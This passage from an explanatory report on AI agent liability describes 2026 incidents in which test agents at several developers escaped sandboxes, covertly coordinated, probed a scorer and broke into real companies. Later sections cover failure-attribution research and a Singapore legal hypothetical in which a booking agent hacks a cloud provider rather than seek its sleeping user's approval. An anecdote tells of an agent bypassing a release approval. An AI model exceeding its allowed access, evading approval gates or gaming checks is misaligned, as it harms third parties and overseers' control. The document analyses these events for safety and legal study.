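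The agents used the service to leave messages for one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, this took only the permissions that an agent needed to install packages. Reaching the internet was harder, and the agents did it by exploiting previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI had therefore built a real barrier to the internet but left a gap in the barrier between agents.

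About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI names cheating by looking up solutions online as a primary cause. METR examined some 1,300 trajectories, with AI agents doing much of the reading, and concluded that the attackers mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The attackers had already worked out the flags by a shortcut but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

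The choice of tasks contributed to the breaches. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. METR found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark. OpenAI now trains its models to report the problem or stop when a task is broken.

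OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 server processes of Hugging Face's live platform and downloaded four private code repositories. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that Hugging Face confirmed the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and later into OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face had to detect and contain the attack, although neither it nor its users had any part in the test.

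### The warnings before July

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

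The earlier question of which company knew what also applies to teams within OpenAI. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. This may explain why nobody stopped the tests, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which decides how its teams share information. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to an alarm, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

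OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on blame. OpenAI writes in the blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report that they "could have". "Should have" comes close to an admission of a mistake, while "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the version in use in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made this estimate with hindsight, and the version it had in July may have been worse. The purpose of the test doesn't justify leaving the monitor off, because a monitor that only alerts staff would change the result little, unlike a filter that blocks hacking.

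In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that using the scaffolding and system prompt from its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests on 20 July and, five days later, all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful results, for its latest models intended for release. It now requires reasoning monitors during reinforcement learning and testing whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools. After a severe alarm, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let a run continue although they knew what it was doing. Under the new rule, they would be expected to pause it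 even if they were unsure whether the alarm was real.

### An open connection at a contractor

Anthropic began checking its own tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. All six involved an environment from Irregular, a firm that runs hacking tests for several AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines did have access because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The earliest incident dates from April, and neither company noticed the mistake until July.

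In four of the runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice target, so it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

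Anthropic considers these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits most of what the agents did, since Anthropic had given them false information about where they were, but it fits less well where a model had evidence that this information was false. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real but carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the unreleased model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

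Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes the same confusion of names, in which Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It entered the other systems with credentials it had found in public repositories. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google says Gemini stopped by itself each time before doing further damage. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

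Much less is public about Meta's case, which also involved Irregular. ETV Bharat reports only Meta's position that its AI had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack. Both statements would be true of an agent that used an open connection and guessed a weak password, so readers can infer little from them about how serious the breach was. Press reports also list OpenAI among the developers affected by Irregular's tests, but the attack on Hugging Face was separate because it began in an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

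Trying to reach the internet from each machine before the test would probably have revealed the open connection. No such check would have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service. A designer can prepare for unknown flaws only by adding a second barrier, watching the agents and reacting quickly. OpenAI's original boundary is therefore easier to excuse than the one Irregular and Anthropic failed to verify. But OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to excuse, because it had already seen its agents get out, while Anthropic had no such warning in April.

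### Dividing the fault with a contractor

Anthropic writes that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but it doesn't concede sole liability. It also lists precautions that either company could have taken, such as watching the tests as they ran.

Irregular was probably best placed to close the connection, because one fix in its environments could protect several developers, much as Railway's delay protected all of its customers. By Anthropic's account, Irregular had also chosen the fictional company's name, and a quick search would have turned up a real company with the same name. Irregular told the press that it had fixed all known issues on its side, and Google says its testing partner changed its processes, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*.

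The developers knew more about their own unreleased models. Anthropic chose to run Claude without its usual safeguards and wrongly told it in the prompt that it had no internet access. A developer can ask a contractor for proof that an environment is closed before handing over such a model, and can read the trajectories afterwards. Anthropic didn't find the April breach until it looked for breaches in July.

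Developers can still use tests built by others. Anthropic says outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could create alone, and an independent assessment. But one contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once, and the developer and contractor may each assume that the other has tested the connection. A contract could at least specify who must test it.

### When the people affected found out

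| Developer | When the breach happened | When the developer found out | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July, with one of three not yet reached | 30 July |
| Google | May | End of July | Date unclear | 18 September |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face informed law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. California's attorney general later stated that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI says that its own alarm on 19 July led it to stolen credentials, and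 that Hugging Face then confirmed the connection.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems, and without Anthropic's review they might never have learned of it. Google also seems to have learned about its May breaches because of that review, which OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July, and Irregular informed the affected AI developers at the end of that month.

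The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the hacks only after The Wall Street Journal had written about them. Google felt they did not require public disclosure because its safety measures had worked as intended. It also says it made sure the three companies knew, and they needed the information most. But the measure that worked was Gemini stopping after it had already entered somebody else's system, and other developers could have used that information when choosing how to test their models.

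Such breaches may also affect people who have no dealings with an AI company. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI's agents accessed government databases with sensitive health information. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report on the same lawsuit, says the systems belonged to foreign governments. Patients can't monitor a government's servers, so they depend on the developer to tell the government and on the government to tell them, and either can cause a delay.

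OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators but made only 27 public, SGGP writes, citing the lawsuit. Not every loss of control in a test harms an outsider, but the public can't yet rule out that some of the more than 50 others had victims who haven't been told.

### What outsiders have checked

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the attack. Three people spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it about $400,000 of free access to its models, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

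The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned repairs. METR's report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents did in July but provides little evidence on whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May or June. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to go further by tracing the causes in training and assessing whether a developer's countermeasures would address those causes.

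Anthropic announced that it was in talks with METR about a review with access to all trajectories, and still described the review as planned in a later post on its changes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes. Information about Google's and Meta's cases comes mostly from company statements and press reports.

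Public authorities have concentrated on OpenAI. State attorneys general demanded answers from it in August, as did senators from both parties in September. On 16 November, California sued it for public nuisance and unfair competition. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the state wants the court to require monitoring and secure test environments and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The same day, it announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release tests, according to Mills's *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (2026).

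Sostav reports that Public Citizen and other non-profit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX a few days earlier to suspend further AI development. California's allegations were untested in court when filed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. Such intent matters more for computer-access crimes than for a claim of carelessness.

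### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals.

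OpenAI has a reasonable case that an engineer on call in June could hardly have been expected to predict the attack in detail. Nobody had told the company about the flaws in the package service, and it describes the incident as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents. Even one of the outside investigators, a specialist in such risks, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

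But a negligence claim would generally require OpenAI to have foreseen only the type of harm, not hundreds of cooperating agents. ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into computers, so anyone who runs it has to allow for the possibility that the model can. OpenAI had also known for years that models look for ways to cheat on their tasks. Above all, by 7 July it knew that its agents had got out before. It had good reason to expect them to keep looking for flaws, even if it didn't know all the ones they might find.

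Each disclosure also makes the next breach easier to foresee. After 21 July, no developer could plausibly claim it had never considered that an agent might escape a test, and after 30 July, none could assume without checking that a contractor's environment was closed. These disclosures can't be held against Anthropic for its April incident or Google for its May incident, because they came later. KPBS reports that OpenAI and outside researchers have found more incidents since the summer, but how foreseeable each one was depends on when it happened, not when it was found.

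When a company publishes its mistakes, it makes later ones harder to excuse and may supply evidence for a lawsuit over those it disclosed. California, for example, drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures. If companies can avoid both problems by keeping quiet, voluntary disclosure won't last long, which is a good reason to make it compulsory.

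## Tracing a failure to its source: experiments and their legal use

After a company admits that its agent caused harm, someone still has to find out which part of the system failed. A wrong refund at the lamp shop could come from the model misreading the e-mail, a search that returned an old returns policy, a vague instruction or a false note in memory. The shop, the software firm and the model developer control different parts, and each would prefer to blame the others. Unless someone can test their explanations, the most persuasive company may win the argument.

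Tracing a failure gets harder when several agents divide the work, in what engineers call a multi-agent system. Suppose the software firm splits the refund agent in two: one agent reads the e-mails and the other makes the payments. A customer writes that one of her two lamps is cracked. The first agent passes on "order 4471, arrived damaged", and the second refunds the full £80. The second agent made the wrong payment, but it followed the message it received. The error could be traced to the first agent, which left out the number of broken lamps, or to the firm, which designed a handoff with no field for it.

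### Finding the agent and the step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find the source of such failures. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, human experts marked the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

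The researchers presented the records to models in three ways. In "all-at-once", the model reads the whole record and names the agent and step at fault. In "step-by-step", it reads in order and stops at the first step it labels decisive. In "binary search", it selects which half of the record contains the error, then repeats the process on that half. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

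The agent responsible for a failure is much easier to identify than the step where it went wrong, because a run involves about four to six agents on average but can have more than a hundred steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, reading the whole run at once, named the right agent in 59.8% of runs from one part of the dataset and the right step in 6.9%. It concludes that such a judge "often blames the right agent for the wrong reason". That is little help to the software firm, which needs to know whether to repair the search, the instructions or the handoff.

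Accuracy has since risen a good deal. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the right agent in 72.3% of the same 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar figures, 72.3% and 50.0%. Deng and colleagues' method uses a model to map which earlier steps each step drew information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent compared two rankings at step 16, and the system gave a wrong count at step 19. The table from step 12 contained the missing film, so the method correctly blamed the comparison at step 16.

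Newer models account for only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues reran the 2025 methods with current models, binary search found the exact step in up to 37.5% of runs and all-at-once in at most 17.9%. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used the older GPT-4o and still found the step in 50.0% of runs from automatically assembled systems, though only in 32.8% of those from a hand-built one. An investigator who will read the neighbouring steps anyway also gains less from the newer methods than these figures suggest. All-at-once came within three steps of the error in 61% to 73% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 72% for Deng and colleagues' method.

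Deng and colleagues identified the exact step that caused the failure in 80.3% of cases on part of *Who&When Pro*, a newer benchmark with 12,326 failures. The benchmark's makers replayed successful runs partway and then inserted an error. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they kept only the errors that turned success into failure. They therefore know the cause with more certainty than experts who read a record afterwards.

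But inserted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple program that examined the words of each step's reasoning, without comparing steps, and picked out the error in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. On a different benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Models that had not trained on the benchmark's answers made little use of the clue that Xu and Gao examined most closely, so their audit doesn't discredit the 80.3%. But a buyer of a specially trained fault-finder has good reason to ask how it performs on natural failures.

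### Disagreement about what counts as the source

These scores depend on there being one correct answer, but people can reasonably choose different steps from the same record. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts independently labeled 220 failures, then settled doubtful cases together. The experts' agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

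Which component gets blamed also depends on the instructions given to the experts. Who&When looks for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, so if a later component was supposed to catch such a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that component. If the lamp shop's first agent misreads the e-mail and a checking agent lets the error through, Who&When would blame the first agent, and Chen and colleagues would blame the checking agent.

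Either rule is defensible for engineers, who mainly want to know what to repair. But a company might apply the second rule to people. The clerk who reads the fortieth draft of the day is also there to catch mistakes, so if she missed a mistaken refund, this rule would treat the failure as starting with her. She would then be in the moral crumple zone because of a labelling convention.

Sorting failures into types involves similar decisions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks and assigned 44.2% of the failures to system design. The same paper also gives the share as 41.8% and 37.2%, so it is safer to say "about two fifths". *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same taxonomy, gives the remaining shares as 32.3% for misalignment between agents and 23.5% for poor checking of the result.

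The designers' share of the blame could be higher or lower than 44.2%. That figure includes 11.8 points for agents that disobeyed their assigned task, which could just as well be the model's fault. But the category for poor checking includes runs in which nothing checked the result at all, and that omission is part of the system's design. The same researchers found better evidence of the designers' influence when they tried to repair the systems, and improved some by changing the design while keeping the model. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure, and warns that people may take automated labels as definitive explanations.

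### Changing one thing and running it again

A claim about what caused a failure is also a claim about what would have happened otherwise. Liao and colleagues have a model judge whether correcting a step would have saved the run, but without a rerun this is only an informed opinion. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sets a stricter standard in its title, which is to make the change and run the agent again. Chen and colleagues did this and raised accuracy in identifying the exact step modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%, though their method reran only steps it had already identified as possible causes.

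Suppose the software firm copies the lamp shop's refund agent, connects it to a fake payment service so that no money moves, and runs it thousands of times on the same set of e-mails. The firm tries two repairs: better retrieval, which helps the agent find the right order and policy, and better instructions, which state that a refund covers only the damaged lamp. The numbers in this example are invented.

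| Version of the agent | Runs that fail |
|---|---|
| Original | 20% |
| Better retrieval | 4% |
| Better instructions | 5% |
| Both | 1% |

Better retrieval alone gains 16 percentage points and better instructions alone gain 15. Together they gain only 19, not 31, because many failures would disappear with either repair. If neither repair causes new failures and no failure needs both, then of every 20 failures, 12 would disappear with either repair, 4 only with better retrieval and 3 only with better instructions, while 1 would remain.

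The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each repair's gain over the orders in which the firm could make the repairs. If the firm repairs retrieval first, that gains 16 points and repairing the instructions adds 3. If it repairs the instructions first, that gains 15 points and repairing retrieval adds 4. Retrieval is therefore assigned 10 points, the average of 16 and 4, and the instructions 9, the average of 15 and 3, which together make up the full gain of 19. This splits the 12 shared failures equally between the two.

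This calculation divides the causal contribution among the repairs but doesn't divide the blame, because it leaves out what anyone knew, how much work each repair required and whose job it was. Suppose the firm controls the retrieval and the shop writes the instructions. If the firm's manual had told the shop to add the missing sentence, and better retrieval would have taken months to build, most people would mainly blame the shop. If the firm had known about a fault in its search and kept quiet, most people would mainly blame the firm, even though the values would still be 10 and 9.

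The shares also depend on which repairs are on the list. If the firm adds a software check to the list that would block every wrong refund by itself, the check gets 8.5 points, retrieval falls from 10 to 6 and the instructions fall from 9 to 5.5, even though neither the retrieval nor the instructions have changed. A party that can choose the list in a dispute can therefore reduce its own share.

In a negligence case, a court would usually start by asking whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. On the assumptions above, better retrieval would have prevented 16 of every 20 failures and better instructions 15 of every 20. Each omission therefore probably caused any given wrong refund, and neither the firm nor the shop can deny causing it by blaming the other. The court would still have to decide whether either was careless.

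A court needs more than these averages to decide about order 4471, so the firm should restart that run from its saved context and repeat it many times, with and without each repair. If the agent pays the wrong sum in 90 of 100 repeats without a repair, but in only 2 of 100 with better retrieval, that is strong evidence about this refund. But reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 4% from one of 5% would take several thousand runs of each version, so a hundred runs are too few to rank the two repairs.

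### What the record must contain

The firm can restart the run only if it kept the right records. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the records, leaving mainly the outputs, accuracy in identifying the exact step that caused the failure fell from 30% to 17%. They also estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers can't reliably find the source of the failure from outputs alone.

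| What to record | What it would settle in the lamp shop |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step | Whether the returns policy and the £50 rule reached the model |
| Versions of the model, prompts, tools and settings | Whether a rerun uses the same agent that made the mistake |
| Permission decisions | Whether a gate held the refund, who approved it and what the screen displayed |
| Changes to memory | Who first claimed that customers can keep broken lamps |
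| Handoffs | What the first agent sent and what the second received |

Chen and colleagues' format covers the context, the configuration, tool results and messages between agents. It has no separate entries for permission decisions or changes to memory, and disputes about an approval or a stored note would be hard to settle without such entries. For handoffs, *CoLFA* (2026) groups the related steps on both sides so that a model can compare how each agent handled the information. A record arranged this way would make it fairly obvious that the number of lamps was missing.

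Some records are unreadable. Suppose the compaction service returns an encrypted summary that the model can use but the shop and the software firm can't read. They can't check whether the £50 rule survived, but they could restart the run from the encrypted summary, add the rule and see whether the agent now asks the owner first. If it does, the rule had probably been lost or weakened. This test works only while the model developer keeps that version of the model running and accepts old summaries, and the developer may be a party to the dispute.

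Other records cover only one company's system. The payment company has the refund request but not the e-mail that led to it, while the software firm has the e-mail but perhaps not the model's hidden reasoning. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway could confirm the request it had received but not what the agent had been doing beforehand. A shared reference number on every request would let investigators match the records later without each company handing over everything in advance. The customer has none of these records, so if she sues, she depends on a court to order disclosure or on a legal presumption that makes her case easier to prove.

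Complete records contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so one stolen archive could do more harm than years of wrong refunds. The records may also reveal the software firm's prompts to a competitor, or supply evidence against the company that kept them. Some of these risks are avoidable. Investigators running a test need to know what a payment key could do but don't need the key itself, so the software can record only the key's scope. An independent examiner could read the firm's prompts under a duty of confidence, as METR did with OpenAI's trajectories.

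The shop should decide how long to keep the rest of the records based on what the agent can do. If the agent only drafts replies for a clerk, a few weeks of full records may be enough. If it can pay out money, the shop has good reason to keep them for as long as a customer can dispute a refund, and to let only a few people read them. Customers who ask the shop to delete their data would then sometimes have to wait. That is a real loss of privacy, but without the records they could not prove what the agent did to them.

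### Whether an agent's explanation is evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The model has this text in its context when it produces the action, so the text can affect what the agent does. The text also helps investigators find errors. When Xu and Gao removed it from the records of one system, three current models became 42 to 46 percentage points less accurate at finding the error. But text that helps locate an error may not give the true reason for it. Cemri and colleagues put 13.2% of the failures they classified in a separate category for agents whose reasoning and actions don't match.

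A "confession" is much weaker evidence, because the model writes it afterwards in answer to a question. The model may have the record in its context, if compaction hasn't removed it, but it has no memory of choosing the action beyond what that text contains. It produces an explanation that fits the text, including the question, and the question may supply the rule that the agent admits to breaking, as Yue's question did. Courts take a person's confession seriously partly because people remember what they did and seldom admit to something that will hurt them, and neither reason applies to an agent.

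A second model's analysis also has weaknesses. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, models judged whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a failure. The weaker models too often blamed the task and defended the agent with plausible arguments. The best model, which could run code and tests, came close to human agreement. A court that receives such an analysis should ask which tests the model ran.

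An agent's explanation can still suggest what to test. If it writes that it refunded both lamps because the policy promises a refund for damaged orders, the firm can reword that sentence in the policy and run the case again. If the agent now refunds only one lamp, the explanation has some support. If it still refunds both, the old wording was not needed for the mistake. The firm can also ask the agent to explain a wrong refund that it never made. If it apologises and gives a reason, its explanations of real mistakes deserve little weight.

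## Singapore's class-booking hypothetical: fault and strict liability

After an investigator has found where an agent went wrong, a court may still have to decide who pays for the damage. The Singapore lawyers IMDA brought together in 2026 considered this question using a hypothetical case in which everyone involved seems to have behaved fairly sensibly. Their discussion paper covers private law, mainly Singapore's, and makes no policy recommendations. Most of the group thought existing law could handle many cases, but they expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties.

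In the hypothetical, company Y provides a personal assistant that operates a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would. Y's terms allow everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings, forbid illegal ones and make users responsible for whatever the agent does. One user, Alice, stores a document containing her phone number and card details with a cloud provider, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it takes any high-impact action, such as buying something or opening sensitive data she hasn't already authorised it to access.

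One day Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get it. The hack prolongs the outage, which costs Z money, and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. According to its written reasoning, the agent regarded the hack as a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might soon be full. Z and its customers want compensation.

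### Duty of care toward strangers

To win in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them loss that was not too remote. In Singapore, whether a duty exists depends on whether harm to the claimant was foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough (proximity), and whether there are policy reasons against imposing a duty.

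The group generally agreed that each company could foresee that its carelessness might harm people like Z. Proximity was harder to establish. Y has no contract with Z and may not know that Alice stores anything there. If Y owes Z a duty merely because its agent can reach Z's website, it seems to owe one to everyone with a website. One possible answer is that companies intend their agents to be used on a large scale, and that people already expect companies to fix security holes. Some members added that whoever controls where and how an agent operates ought to have its potential victims in mind.

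The argument from control seems strong enough to support a narrow duty. Y built its agent to work on other companies' websites, so harm to the owners of those sites is foreseeable. A duty to take care that the agent doesn't break into those sites wouldn't make Y responsible for other losses that strangers might suffer. Z's customers are one step further away, but they are the people a break-in at a cloud provider is most likely to hurt.

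Duty is much easier to establish when the victim is the company's own customer, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but Air Canada's policy excluded claims after travel. The tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty as a provider dealing with a consumer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The correct rule was on another page of the website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one page against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages.

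The tribunal in *Moffatt* refused to treat the airline's chatbot as separately responsible because it was part of the airline's website. By the same reasoning, Y could not blame its agent as if it were someone else. But Moffatt had relied on what the airline's chatbot wrote, while Z had no dealings with Y. *Moffatt* was also a straightforward consumer dispute and does not bind American courts, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq.

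### Breach and control over the scaffolding

A defendant breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable person in its position would. To apply this standard to agents, the group started from what each party controlled. Most members thought a party would fail to meet the standard if it had too few safeguards in the area it controlled. On this view, a claimant can point to an approval gate, for example, as a precaution that a particular company could have taken but didn't.

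The model developer controls training and safety tests. It could train the model to follow users' instructions and refuse illegal acts, and tell the companies that build on the model about remaining weaknesses, such as how often it fails to ask for confirmation. Members disagreed about how much more to expect. Some would limit the developer's responsibility to general risks, because it can't anticipate every use of its model. Others argued that the developer should do more, because nobody has more control over the model's basic behavior. This disagreement may not matter much in Alice's case. Breaking into a computer is a general risk whatever task the agent is doing, so a developer should have to guard against it even on the narrower view.

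The tooling provider's software, which carries out the agent's clicks, worked properly. Whether the provider should have blocked the attack depends on how the agent got in. A list of forbidden sites would have helped if the agent had used a website known to be harmful. If it guessed a password on Z's login page, its clicks would have looked much like those of a customer who had forgotten her password.

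Y controls the agent's standing instructions, its tools, the order of its steps and any approval features. Under the paper's approach, Y should test whether the agent follows instructions, give users ways to oversee it and disclose remaining risks. Alice's rule, like Summer Yue's, was only text in a prompt, and Y was the party that could have enforced it in software. But an approval gate is harder to build here than for refunds, because a payment is a single request that software can hold, while a break-in through a browser may consist of dozens of individually harmless clicks.

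Y could more easily have tested the agent in the situation that led to the hack, with an obstacle, a deadline and a user who doesn't answer. One member of the group described a similar real case. An agent had fixed a bug but wasn't allowed to release the fix without approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval requirement. The member used this example to show that guardrails may not be enough, but it also suggests that a careful provider should test what its agent does when nobody is there to approve. If the agent keeps getting around the rule in such tests, the provider can restrict its tools or delay the launch.

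Nobody in the group could say exactly how many safeguards are reasonable. A provider that builds an autonomous agent deliberately leaves the details to it, and a claimant can always think of one more rule the provider should have added. Courts usually weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. On that basis, Y should have to do more than the maker of an agent that only suggests classes, because Y's agent can log in to websites and spend money.

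The group proposed holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", since Y markets its agent to the general public. A court could still expect more of an expert, much as it may distinguish between executive and non-executive directors. Alice had written a sensible rule and repeated it with every task. She could also have watched the agent work, but members worried about burdening users with constant monitoring when their agents may do something unexpected at any moment. Having to watch the agent until midnight would have defeated the purpose of delegating the booking. The group also considered having people approve significant decisions while software monitors routine ones, which would be more reasonable.

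Z's own conduct matters too. The hypothetical assumes that Z had industry-standard security. If Z's security had fallen short of that standard, a court might find Z partly to blame for its own loss (contributory negligence) and reduce its compensation. Z's customers might also have a claim against it. The group left open whether websites should take special precautions against agents, such as puzzles meant to keep automated visitors out. It may become fairer to expect such precautions as more websites invite agents.

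### Whether better precautions would have helped

The claimants must also show that the breach caused their loss. The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it acknowledges her rule and sets it aside, so a better-worded prompt would probably have made no difference. But the group doubted that such text always reflects how a model reached its decision.

If the text is accurate, the claimants would also be unlikely to win by showing that Y should have added another written warning, because the agent would probably have ignored that too. They would need to identify a safeguard outside the model, or a test that would have led Y to restrict the agent. Several members thought the technical proof might be practically impossible for an ordinary claimant, while others thought it was a familiar kind of problem that courts could deal with gradually.

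### The risk, the type and the manner of harm

A careless defendant does not have to pay for every consequence of its carelessness. The group distinguished three things a person might foresee. The first is the risk of some harm to the claimant, which matters for the duty of care. The second is the type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss, which limits the damages. The third is how the harm comes about, which generally doesn't matter.

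IMDA cites the classic illustration, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963. Workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The boy won his case because a child might easily burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion. IMDA also gives the example of a company whose trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could foresee that a trading agent might cause financial losses, if only through bad trades.

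For Alice's agent, the result depends heavily on how the harm is described. If the type of harm is "exposure of personal data", Y could foresee it, because its agent handles such data every day. If it is "damage from a cyberattack", Y can argue, as the paper does, that hacking was an abnormal escalation for an assistant that books restaurants. IMDA concedes that there can be a fine line between the type of harm and the manner in which it happens. The broader description, exposure of personal data, seems better here because the harm to Z's customers is that strangers have their data, and the break-in is how that happened.

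Two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their agents. Those disclosures made such an attack easier to foresee. But the agents were taking hacking tests, so Y could still argue that its booking assistant was different.

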